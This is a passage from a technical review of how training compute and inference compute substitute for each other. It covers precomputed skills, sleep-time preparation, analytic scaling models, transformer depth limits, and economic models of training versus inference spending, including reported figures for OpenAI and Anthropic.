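The skill beat reasoning on two tests and recovered more than half of the benefit of reasoning on the others. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, which the model attempted three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain. With a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the skill for retail support lowered the success rate from 60.0% to 55.8%.

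Writing a skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44. This excludes the cost of the earlier tasks, but a company would often already have records of those. On telecom support, the skill saved 1,546 output tokens per conversation, or about 0.6 cents at an assumed price of $4 per million tokens. At that rate, the savings would cover even the $2.44 cost after about 400 conversations.

This calculation leaves out the conversations that only the reasoning model would have resolved. The skill's success rate was 11.7 percentage points lower than the reasoning model's, so u is 0.117. The average saving, s − ue, falls to zero when e is about 5 cents. If resolving a customer's problem is worth more than that, the company should pay for the reasoning, however many conversations it handles.

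Singh and colleagues suggest that reasoning stayed ahead on telecom support because those tasks depend on long chains of details specific to one customer, such as their line and plan. In retail, by contrast, much of the reasoning went into working out the same procedure again each time.

### Working before the question arrives

A model can also do some work after training but before a query arrives. For example, a coding assistant has access to a project's files before the programmer asks about them. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study this kind of context in advance, guess what users might ask and write down useful inferences. When a question arrived, the model received these notes instead of the original context.

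Lin and colleagues tested the idea by splitting mathematics problems into a description and a final question. With notes prepared from the description, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on grade-school problems and 18% on AIME problems. However, OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the grade-school problems, working without notes was slightly better when the model had plenty of tokens for its answer. The researchers suspect that irrelevant notes distracted the models.

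The fivefold reduction leaves out the tokens used for preparation. When Lin and colleagues included them, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten questions about each context. Preparation was less worthwhile with fewer questions.

That result depends on how they weighted the tokens. They counted each token generated while the user waits as ten generated in advance, because fast responses use chips less efficiently. Suppose preparation takes 5,000 tokens and saves 1,000 per question. If all tokens count equally, the savings match the preparation after five questions. With the tenfold weighting, they exceed it after the first. The method therefore makes more sense as a way to use idle chips or shorten waiting times than as a way to reduce FLOPs.

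Lin and colleagues also found that preparation helped more when questions were easier to predict. To measure predictability, they used a separate language model to estimate how likely each question was, given its context, and sorted the questions into five groups. In a more realistic test on software projects, preparation saved about a third of the tokens at low token budgets, but the ordinary method did better at high ones. This test scored only whether the model chose the right files to edit.

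*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stores the results of preparation in a small set of adjustable weights instead of notes. Before clearing its KV cache, the model goes over the recent text several times and updates these weights. It then has to answer in a single pass. On mathematics problems that took six operations, going over the text four times instead of once raised accuracy from 41.9% to 61.5%.

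In that experiment, the model received the question before the text, so it could process the text for that question. A test on chains of linked items is better evidence about preparing for unknown questions, because the model received the starting item and the number of links to follow only after the chains. It made little progress on questions of four or more links with one pass, but began to learn even the 16-link questions with four passes. The extra passes also slow training, roughly in proportion to their number.

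A system that prepares before it knows the question can discard information it later needs. *D-Mem* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that compress old conversations into short summaries, which may omit the details needed to work out when something happened. It addresses the problem by checking the quality of the answer and going back to the full conversation when necessary. *IdleSpec* (2026) has an agent draft several possible next steps while it waits for the result of an action. Once the result arrives, the agent can use one of the drafts or write a new plan if none fits.

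### Prediction and redescription

The distinction between amortized and online computation is most useful for predicting how the balance between training and inference should shift. More queries should favour more training, as Sardana and colleagues found when they chose model sizes for different volumes of use. Preparation should be more useful for repetitive queries, and online computation for varied or changing ones. Lin and colleagues could test this because they measured how predictable the questions were separately from how much preparation helped.

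The explanation can become circular without a separate measure of how much procedure the tasks have in common. Singh and colleagues concluded that telecom tasks need case-by-case reasoning after seeing the skill fall short. If the skill had done well, the same view could have explained that result by treating the tasks as routine. A stronger test would first rate how much procedure the tasks in a set share, then predict how well a skill would do.

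The theory also doesn't predict exchange rates between training and inference compute. The break-even rule needs values for F and s, which have to come from experiments. For example, the rule alone doesn't imply that a tenfold cut in training for Hex requires about 15 times as much search.

The postal chart is also misleading because the clerk can calculate a price that isn't on it, while a language model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. Conversely, training can't teach a model the contents of a document written next year, although it can make the model better at reading it.

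Training can also make computation at inference more useful instead of replacing it, as reinforcement learning does for long reasoning. The break-even rule leaves out this effect because it assumes that advance work only reduces the work on each query.

For a general-purpose model, it isn't clear which queries should count toward F. One pretraining run prepares a model for translation, programming and medical questions, and it might be that no single use justifies all the compute. The rule works better for a specific addition, such as a month of extra training on code. A developer can estimate how much compute that training would take and how much it would save on programming queries, without dividing the original training compute among the model's uses.

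## Theory: solvable models and limits from serial computation

Two recent papers go beyond the break-even rule by calculating the value of extra training and extra samples in models simple enough to solve analytically. Both models are linear and very different from a real transformer, but they help explain why the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies. Other theorists have studied what a transformer can compute in a given number of steps, and have found problems for which this rate has no upper limit.

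### How training changes the value of a sample

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) models a task with many easy instances and a few very hard ones. A pretrained network turns each input into a fixed list of numbers, and training fits only a linear formula that predicts the answer from those numbers. The correct answer varies at random around an average, slightly for easy instances and widely for hard ones. Training uses one draw of the answer per instance. At inference, the system gets k new draws, and a perfect checker counts the instance as solved if any of them is close enough to the prediction.

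After k draws, the unsolved instances are mostly those with a per-draw success rate below about 1/k. If the share of instances with a success rate below p is proportional to p^h, the failure rate falls as k^(−h). A small h means the task has many very hard instances.

A poorly trained model makes more instances hard, because its predictions are often far from the average answer. Levi's formula for the overall failure rate is

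F ≈ A·k^(−h) + B·k^(−c/L)

where L is the model's average squared error, and A, B and c don't depend on k. With many samples, the term that falls more slowly dominates, so F falls roughly as k^(−b), where b is the smaller of h and c/L. Training reduces L and so raises b, until b reaches h. After that, more training reduces the failure rate only by a constant factor.

For example, suppose that ten times the training data raises b from 1 to 1.5, and that F is k^(−b). With 10 samples, the better-trained model fails on 3.2% of instances, and the original model needs 32 samples to match it, so the exchange rate is 0.5. With 100 samples, the better-trained model fails on 0.1%, and the original model needs 1,000 to match it, so the rate is 1. Training is therefore worth more to someone who draws many samples. Suppose instead that b has settled at 2.5, and that another tenfold increase in data halves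 the failure rate. Drawing 1.3 times as many samples would also halve it, so the rate is 0.12.

To find the best split, Levi fixes the total compute for n training examples and k samples, and minimises W·L + F, where W is the weight on prediction error. At the optimum,

(W·|L′| + F·b′·ln k) / c_n = F·b / (k·c_k)

Here c_n is the compute per training example, c_k is the compute per sample, and L′ and b′ are the changes in L and b from one more example. The left side is the gain from a little more training compute, and the right side is the gain from a little more sampling. The term with b′ is the extra benefit of making every sample more useful. It shifts the best split toward training while b is still rising and disappears once b settles, so the best split then gives sampling a larger share.

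An operator can account for the number of queries, which the formula omits, by setting c_k to the compute for one more sample on every query the model will serve. Heavy use then makes c_k large, as in the combined version of the Train-to-Test laws.

Levi tested the prediction on images that several people had labelled, using their disagreement to measure difficulty. In another test, a small language model was trained on a larger one's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 grade-school mathematics questions. In both tests, b rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off. The image test is somewhat artificial because it treats the ten categories as the numbers 0 to 9, so a disagreement between categories 0 and 9 counts as much larger than one between 3 and 4.

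The theory also has gaps. A language model samples from its own answers, not from the correct one. Levi argues that this changes only the constants, but the formula for that case doesn't include the instance's difficulty, so it is unclear where the hard instances would come from. The derivation of c/L also leaves out the easiest instances. Their correct answers hardly vary, so if the prediction is slightly too far off, a draw is very unlikely to match the prediction, even with a huge number of draws.

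Brown and colleagues fitted curves to Llama 3's results on MATH. The exponent was nearly the same for both model sizes, and the larger model's advantage came mostly from a smaller constant. In Levi's terms, both models would be close to the plateau. But Levi's theory describes one model trained on more data, not models of two sizes, and Levi expects the plateau to vary between models.

### When the judge can be wrong

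In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) replace the perfect checker with a judge that can make mistakes. They also use linear regression, but their model produces a bell curve of possible answers instead of a single prediction. The curve has standard deviation s, and its centre is Δ away from the true answer. The system draws k answers from the curve, and the judge scores each one by how close it is to the judge's estimate of the right answer. A temperature controls how strongly the system favours high scores, and at zero it always picks the highest-scoring answer.

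With a judge that is exactly right and a temperature of zero, the average squared error for large k is

(π·s²/k²) · exp(Δ²/s²)

The distance from the truth to the nearest of k samples shrinks as 1/k, so the squared error shrinks as 1/k². The exponential factor increases the error when the model's curve is centred far from the truth relative to its standard deviation s. If the curve is centred on the truth, 10 samples reduce the squared error to about 3% of s². If the centre is off by 2s, the same accuracy takes 7.4 times as many samples, and if it is off by 3s, 90 times as many.

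Halder and Pehlevan then compare a percentage increase in samples with the same percentage increase in training data. Each 1% increase in samples reduces the error by about 2%. More data helps by reducing Δ, which exists because the model starts with a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible, that pulls its predictions toward zero. If data is already ample, each 1% increase in data reduces the error by about 2q/(1 − 2q) percent, where

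q = (d/n)² · σ²/γ⁴

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input variables, σ is the noise in the training answers and γ is the width of the prior. The inputs have variance 1 and the true weights are typically of size 1. Adding samples helps more than adding data as long as q is below one-third. This requires an accurate judge, plenty of data, low noise and a prior wide enough not to distort the predictions much.

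The comparison uses percentages rather than FLOPs. If training compute is proportional to n and inference compute to k, the best split allocates compute to training and inference in proportion to their percentage gains. The table shows this split for a model with ten examples per input variable and a prior of width 0.1.

| Noise in the training answers (σ) | Reduction in error from doubling the data | Reduction in error from doubling the samples | Inference compute at the best split, relative to training compute |
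|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 75% | About 100 times |
| 0.02 | 3% | 75% | About 23 times |
| 0.04 | 14% | 75% | About 4 times |

The advantage of sampling shrinks as the task gets harder, which in this setup means that the data is noisier. The model then relies more on its prior, so its predictions are further off and extra data corrects them more. This definition of difficulty is narrower than the one used in experiments, where difficulty is measured by success rate.

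The noise is about the same for every input and the model is already well trained, so training doesn't change how quickly the error falls with more samples, unlike in Levi's model. If q rises above one-half, the few inputs on which the model is far off dominate the average, and the error falls more slowly than 1/k². More training would then make each sample more useful, as in Levi's model.

When the judge is wrong by a distance g, more samples bring the chosen answer closer to the judge's answer, so the squared error approaches g² instead of zero. If g is a tenth of s, the error after 18 samples is about twice g², so further sampling can at most halve it. With a worse judge, extra samples can increase the error. By the paper's large-k formula, the error eventually rises with k if the model is centred on the truth and g is more than about 0.7s.

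Choosing less strictly can limit the damage from a poor judge. Halder and Pehlevan find that the best selection temperature is often above zero and falls as the judge improves. For very weak selection, they also show, without relying on the linear model, that choosing by score helps if answers with higher scores tend to have lower errors.

Halder and Pehlevan checked these predictions with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the error was lowest at a limited number of samples. With a judge trained to check each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost steadily, though more slowly than 1/k². They describe this as qualitative agreement, since the experiments don't measure the quantities in the formulas.

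### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes all its input tokens at the same time, one layer after another. Training fixes the number of layers, so a longer problem gets more parallel computation but the same number of sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that anything a transformer computes in one pass can be reproduced by a circuit whose longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow with the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

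The problems that these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems an ordinary program solves quickly lie outside this class, including solving systems of linear equations. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such system exactly in one pass once the systems are large enough. The theorem covers every setting of the weights, so more training can't remove the limit.

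### What written steps add

A model gets around this limit by writing intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass that can build on the results of earlier passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power this adds.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
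|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking five cups through a series of swaps |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |

To track the cups, the model writes down their arrangement after every swap. At each step, it only has to look up the latest arrangement and the next swap, which it can do in a single pass. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result in which written steps let a shallow model solve problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

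Generated tokens add sequential steps only if they carry intermediate results forward. Repeating a fixed phrase such as "Let me think" gives the model more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, because the model could process all the copies at once. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, such filler still improved factual recall, which may depend more on finding stored information than on a chain of deductions.

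These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many to run in practice.

### Deeper models

Developers can also add sequential steps by training a model with more layers, which increases both training and inference compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the number of layers needs to grow only as log n for problems like tracking the cups or finding connections in a network. To solve the same problems, a model of fixed depth would need either a number of written steps that grows faster than log n or a width that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

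By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to track a machine's state through 107 symbols or find connections among 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000 symbols or 2.1 billion points. Every four extra layers double the number of symbols. For problems like these, developers can use training compute to replace written steps by making the model deeper, but only making it wider is a very poor substitute.

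### When neither width nor samples will do

Some problems seem to need far more sequential steps. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with depth that grows only as a power of log n. (Yuxi Liu's group is separate from the Liu and colleagues who tested a 1-billion-parameter model against a 405-billion-parameter one.) Tracking the cups isn't inherently serial by this definition, since log n layers are enough.

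The standard example of a problem believed to be inherently serial is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Each gate depends on earlier gates, and no general shortcut is known. A model can solve the problem easily by evaluating the gates one after another and writing down each result. As far as anyone knows, a model with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to solve it without writing down intermediate results.

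Parallel sampling has the same difficulty. A system could guess all the intermediate results at once and then check in parallel whether each follows from the ones before. But if a calculation has 40 steps with two equally likely results each, a random guess gets all 40 right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, while a model that works in sequence needs 40 steps. Adding a step to the calculation doubles the number of guesses but adds only one step to the sequential work.

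Some exchanges have no finite rate that holds for problems of every length. For any one length, some width or number of samples would be enough, so the rate is finite, but it rises without limit as the problems get longer.

More inference compute doesn't always mean more sequential computation. Liu and colleagues prove this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the output over many passes. If the network can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass, more passes don't take it beyond TC⁰. The theorem assumes a well-trained model and an output of fixed size, so it may not apply to every diffusion model that writes long text.

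Liu and colleagues cite evidence from real models on four mathematics benchmarks, where longer reasoning chains beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because voting levels off even on problems that don't require serial computation. Replacing voting with a perfect checker would make the comparison a better test.

### Worst cases and typical tasks

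All these limits concern exact answers to the hardest instances of a problem as its size grows. They reveal little about a typical query, which has a limited length and may have a shortcut. In Liu and colleagues' Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions. They think grade-school mathematics is probably inherently serial in general, because each quantity can depend on earlier ones. But most such questions take only a few steps, and the theory doesn't establish how many layers or written steps those need.

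An approximate answer may also take much less sequential computation than an exact one. For example, Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess transformer that played strongly, but not perfectly, without search.

At the other extreme, for some problems, every known method takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Liu and colleagues note that for these problems the total amount of computation matters more than whether it runs in sequence. So neither a longer chain of thought, a larger model, nor more samples is a general solution.

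## Economic models of the ratio between training and inference spending

A company pays for training and inference out of one budget, so the rate at which one kind of compute can replace the other also determines the most cost-effective way to divide that budget. In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Epoch AI, 2024), Ege Erdil concluded that companies should spend comparable amounts on the two. Later models limit how far one can replace the other, or add customers who pay more for a better model.

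### Why the two amounts should be similar

Suppose a company uses compute T to train a model and compute I to run it over its lifetime, and that 1% more training compute lets it cut inference compute by about s% at the same performance. The extra training takes 0.01T and saves 0.01sI, so more training reduces total compute as long as sI is larger than T. Total compute is lowest when T = sI, where training makes up s/(1 + s) of the total.

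At an exchange rate of 1, where ten times the training compute cuts inference compute to a tenth, total compute is lowest when it is split evenly between the two. For example, a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOPs) on training and 100 on inference could instead use 10 on each, reducing its total from 101 zettaFLOPs to 20.

Erdil also gives an example with an exchange rate of 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOPs, initially split evenly between training and inference. Raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 189 zettaFLOPs, lets inference compute fall by 0.2 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 95. The total drops to about 283, so the even split was wasteful. The formula gives training two-thirds of the budget, or 200 zettaFLOPs. From that split, the same step raises the total to 315, and an equal step in the opposite direction raises it to 317.

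The even split in this example used only about 6% more compute than necessary. The table applies the formula to exchange rates from earlier experiments and estimates, and shows how much extra compute a company would use in each case if it split its budget evenly.

| Exchange rate | Where it comes from | Best share for training | Extra compute with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Upper limit for a small model with search on easy mathematics | 5% | 65% |
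| 0.66 | Released models on GPQA Diamond | 40% | 2% |
| 1.18 | Hex | 54% | 0.3% |
| 1.4 | Forethought's rule of thumb | 58% | 1% |
| 3 | Brief thinking on factual questions | 75% | 14% |

The best split would give one kind of compute ten times as much as the other only if the exchange rate were 10 or 0.1. Epoch AI thinks the evidence that Villalobos and Atkinson collected rules out such extreme values. Easy mathematics questions are an exception, but a general-purpose model also answers harder ones. For a mix of tasks, the relevant rate is the average weighted by each task's inference compute. If four-fifths of inference compute goes to tasks with a rate of 0.5 and one-fifth to tasks with a rate of 3, the average is 1 and the best split is even.

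As long as the exchange rate between training and inference compute is constant, having more users doesn't change the share of spending that goes to each, though it does change the amounts. At a rate of 1, a company that expects a hundred times as many queries should use ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per query. Its total inference compute also rises tenfold.

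### What the result assumes

Epoch AI says its conclusion would most plausibly fail if companies could no longer trade one kind of compute for the other. The formula depends only on the exchange rate near the point where a company operates, but heavier use moves that point. In Sardana and colleagues' optimisation of model size, for example, the rate falls as the model shrinks. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, their method allocates 86% of total compute to training if the model will serve 1 trillion tokens, 57% at 10 trillion and 32% at 100 trillion. Once a company can't usefully shrink its model any further, additional users add only to inference compute.

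The company also has to choose T before it knows how popular the model will be. At a constant rate of 1, overestimating or underestimating demand tenfold leads to 74% more compute than the best choice. The excess is only 17% to 20% under Sardana and colleagues' loss formula, which makes the best model size depend less on demand.

Demand is hard to forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Yet it has signed compute contracts that last from one to 20 years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company can move chips between training and serving as demand changes, but that doesn't change the size of a model it has already released.

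The formula gives training's share of spending at any constant prices, but it gives training's share of FLOPs only when training and inference cost the same per FLOP. For example, if a FLOP of inference costs twice as much as a FLOP of training, the company minimises T + 2I, and the best ratio of T to I doubles. Each unit of I also costs twice as much, so training still gets s/(1 + s) of the money.

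Compute prices differ in practice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to compute rented at short notice and to donation-matching charges. The short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A premium on all compute raises the total bill without changing the best split between training and inference. If a company pays the premium mainly to serve a surge of users, it would have been better off with more training and less inference per query, but it has already trained the model by then.

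The yearly fall in computing prices has a similar effect, because a company that serves a model for several years pays less for a later FLOP of inference than it paid for a FLOP of training. Epoch AI notes that this favours using more compute on inference, although the split of spending between the two need not change.

The formula describes the lifetime of one model, while a company's annual accounts usually combine the cost of training its next model with the cost of serving its current one. Suppose a company trains each model in one year and serves it in the next, and each model's training costs as much as its inference. If spending quadruples from one model to the next, training will take 80% of the money each year.

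### A limit on how far inference can stretch a model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, includes an explicit end to the trade-off. It expresses a system's capability as an equivalent amount of training compute:

capability = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the compute of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. The multiplier ι is the amount of inference a task receives divided by the basic amount, up to a maximum, and m is the exchange rate. With 10³⁰ FLOPs of training, a maximum multiplier of 100 and an exchange rate of 2, the system can do tasks that would otherwise require 10³¹ FLOPs of training. It cannot do a task that requires 10³² FLOPs, however many chips are available to run the model.

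The multiplier applies to each task separately, so easy tasks don't require more compute. A planner in the simulation divides compute between training and inference to maximise the present value of people's consumption. Training adds to the set of tasks that AI can do. Inference determines how much of each task gets done, and extra inference can let AI do harder tasks, but that extra compute is needed each time.

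*GATE* takes its exchange rate of 1 to 2 and its limit on stretching from Villalobos and Atkinson. It works out what follows from those estimates but doesn't test them.

### Twice the chips, more than twice the output

Training is a fixed cost, so a company with more chips can use each one more productively. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* derives the size of this effect by assuming that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output, and that training compute replaces inference compute at a constant rate s. Output is then proportional to I × T^s, where I is inference compute and T is training compute.

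With an exchange rate of 1, doubling only inference compute doubles output, while doubling both training and inference compute quadruples it. At the rate of 1.18 from Hex, doubling both raises output about 4.5-fold. A fixed number of chips produces the most output when a share s/(1 + s) goes to training, where s is the exchange rate. This is the same split as Erdil's.

These increasing returns favour large companies. At an exchange rate of 1, two companies that each train their own model together produce half as much as one company with all their chips.

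A growing company can increase training and inference together and keep their ratio within bounds, so this works even if the trade-off covers only a limited range. But the gains must end at some point, because otherwise a large enough company could produce a token with less than one FLOP. For any given task, more training eventually stops improving performance, and output then grows only in proportion to inference.

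Epoch AI extends the argument to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Each doubling of the chip stock leads to a doubling of accumulated training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes chips never wear out and AI systems never run short of anything else they need. It also ignores the fall in price that usually follows when a company sells much more of a product.

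### Choosing a model for profit

Prices and customers are the subject of Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. Erdil asked how to reach a given performance at the lowest cost, whereas Hao and Merrill ask what performance is worth paying for. They consider one company with no competitors, which chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of tokens to sell, t. The price it can charge per token is

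ω·f(q) − δt

where q is the model's quality. The first term is the most that any customer would pay, which rises with quality. The second is the discount needed to sell more tokens.

The company's costs are (6ND + 2Nt)/E, where E is the number of FLOPs that a dollar buys. One more token costs 2N/E to generate, so profit is highest when the company sells

t* = (ω·f(q) − 2N/E) / (2δ)

At this quantity, the price is halfway between the top price and the cost of a token. If the top price is $10 per million tokens and the cost is $2, the company should charge $6. Suppose a larger model would raise the top price to $12 and the cost to $3. The gap between them would grow from $8 to $9, and profit before training costs, which is proportional to the square of the gap, would rise by 27%. The larger model is worthwhile if its extra training costs less than this increase in profit. If the cost per million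 tokens rose to $4 instead, the gap would stay at $8 and profit before training costs would not rise.

The function f depends on how demanding customers are. Each customer in the model has a minimum quality and buys nothing below it. The parameter γ determines how this minimum varies between customers. At γ = −1, equal increases in quality add equal numbers of customers, so f rises in a straight line. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number of customers. When γ is above 0, the number of customers has an upper limit, and improvements in quality add very few customers near that limit.

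### How spending follows hardware

Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow as hardware improves. With enough text available and γ = 0, training spending grows no faster than E, so if a dollar buys twice as many FLOPs, the company should at most double its training spending, which gives it up to four times the compute. At γ = −1, the limit is about 3.6 times the original spending.

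If the company has already used all the available text, better hardware has the opposite effect, because the amount of text determines the best model size and the company trains the same model for less money. Twice as much text would justify a model about twice the size, with about four times the training compute.

To compare these limits with real trends, Hao and Merrill use estimates that hardware efficiency grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The table gives the resulting limits.

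| γ | What better quality does to the top price | Limit on yearly growth in training spending |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Raises it in a straight line | 8.6-fold |
| −0.77 | Each doubling multiplies it by about 1.7 at high quality | 5-fold |
| 0 | Each doubling adds the same amount | 4.1-fold |

(The paper prints 7.59 for γ = −1, but its formula gives 8.6.) Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill therefore conclude that current growth is too fast to be profitable if γ = 0, and can be profitable only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that customers' willingness to pay barely levels off as models improve.

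That conclusion is too strict, because it compares growth in compute with a limit on spending. A dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOPs each year, so fivefold growth in compute requires only about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is within the 4.1-fold limit for γ = 0. For other values of γ, the same correction moves the threshold from −0.77 to about −0.62.

Those two results are inconsistent, since demand that levels off sooner can't justify more spending. The limit for γ = 0 is probably looser than necessary, and Hao and Merrill believe that their limits could be tightened. Growth below an upper limit may also still be unprofitable. Their warning about hardware is better supported. If chips stopped getting cheaper, fivefold growth in compute would require fivefold growth in spending, which is above the limit even at γ = −1.

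The model also leaves out competition. Anthropic's prospectus says that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that price cuts by competitors may be part of the reason. The model also omits the possibility that better AI systems speed up research on hardware and algorithms, which would make training more valuable than sales alone suggest.

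### Why overtraining never pays in this model

Hao and Merrill prove that the most profitable model never has more training text than its size calls for, no matter how many tokens the company sells. Sardana and colleagues found instead that heavier use favours a smaller model trained on more text.

The difference comes from how the two papers define quality. Hao and Merrill use

q = min(aN^α, bD^β)

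where a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and text. Quality equals the smaller of the two terms, so extra text does nothing once the terms are equal. With α at 0.3, halving the model from that point lowers quality by 19%, and no amount of text can restore it. Under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of half the optimal size can match the larger one with about 20% more training compute.

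Overtraining is unprofitable in Hao and Merrill's model because of the quality function, not because of the monopoly or the customers. For a given quality and number of tokens sold, the company in the model minimises 6ND + 2Nt, the same total that Sardana and colleagues minimise. Replacing Hao and Merrill's quality function with the loss formula would make overtraining profitable.

Hao and Merrill defend their choice of function by calculating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is zero for their function and about 0.76 for the loss formula. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1, as it is in both cases, so Hao and Merrill regard their function as a reasonable approximation.

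For overtraining, however, 0.76 is very different from zero. If the elasticity σ is constant, the best amount of text per parameter rises with the inference load R by a factor of

(1 + R/3)^(σ/(1 − σ))

At R = 3, where training and inference use equal compute, this comes to about nine times as much text per parameter when σ is 0.76. When σ is zero, text per parameter stays the same at every load.

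The same assumption also rules out trading training compute for inference compute. The company can't shrink the model without losing quality, and the model can't improve its answers through search or longer reasoning. How much of the budget goes to training depends on what customers will pay for quality, so Hao and Merrill's theory is not evidence for or against Erdil's even split. Their advice on model size would not hold under a different quality function, though their growth limits might.

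### What companies spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their cloud bills are a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 for OpenAI, and $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion in the same years for Anthropic. The table divides compute spending between serving users and everything else.

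| Company and year | Training and research compute | Inference compute | Share for training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The 2024 figures come from press reports that Epoch AI compiled. They include $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI spread over several years, and total about $1 billion less than the cloud bill. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's split only as roughly even. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that 40% went to inference, which would raise the training and research share to 60%.

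Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference spending indirectly, from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, and treated the whole cost of sales as inference compute.

If T includes all training and research spending, these shares imply exchange rates between about 1 and 2.2. This is close to *GATE*'s range of 1 to 2, so the formula seems to work well. But the result depends on what counts as training and whose inference is included.

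Most research and development compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other uses: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that are never released. Its evidence includes financial documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Epoch AI found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024.

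If final runs also took less than half of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, they cost under $4 billion, compared with about $8 billion for inference. Training's share would then be less than a third, and the implied exchange rate less than 0.5.

Whether to count experiments as training spending depends on why a company runs them. Trial runs that prepare for one large model are part of the cost of that model, and a bigger final run probably needs more of them. Research that improves every later model is more like a separate investment, and can reduce the compute needed for both training and inference. The available accounts don't separate these two kinds of spending.

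OpenAI's figures also leave out some inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this takes up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Including it could lower the 2025 share for training and research from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the compute when other companies' clouds serve its models, so its figures include that inference.

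Fast growth also biases the comparison. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic served each model a year after paying for its training, training's 60% share in 2025 would mean a typical model's inference cost about 2.7 times as much as its training. With a delay of only three months, the two costs would be about equal.

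More recent spending figures don't yet separate training from inference. Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion over nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. It also estimates the total compute of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, but not how they divide it.

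Total research spending can't stand in for spending on research compute, because it also covers other costs such as staff. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures that put OpenAI's research and development spending at about $19 billion. That is more than twice the roughly $8 billion spent on compute for research and development.

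The evidence therefore supports Erdil's conclusion in its broad form. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to spend ten times as much on training as on inference, or the reverse, unless final runs were a very small part of research spending. But exchange rates from well below 0.5 to about 2 all fit the figures, depending on the accounting. The companies may also spend similar amounts on the two for other reasons, such as matching research budgets to what investors will fund.

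### When inference gets cheaper faster

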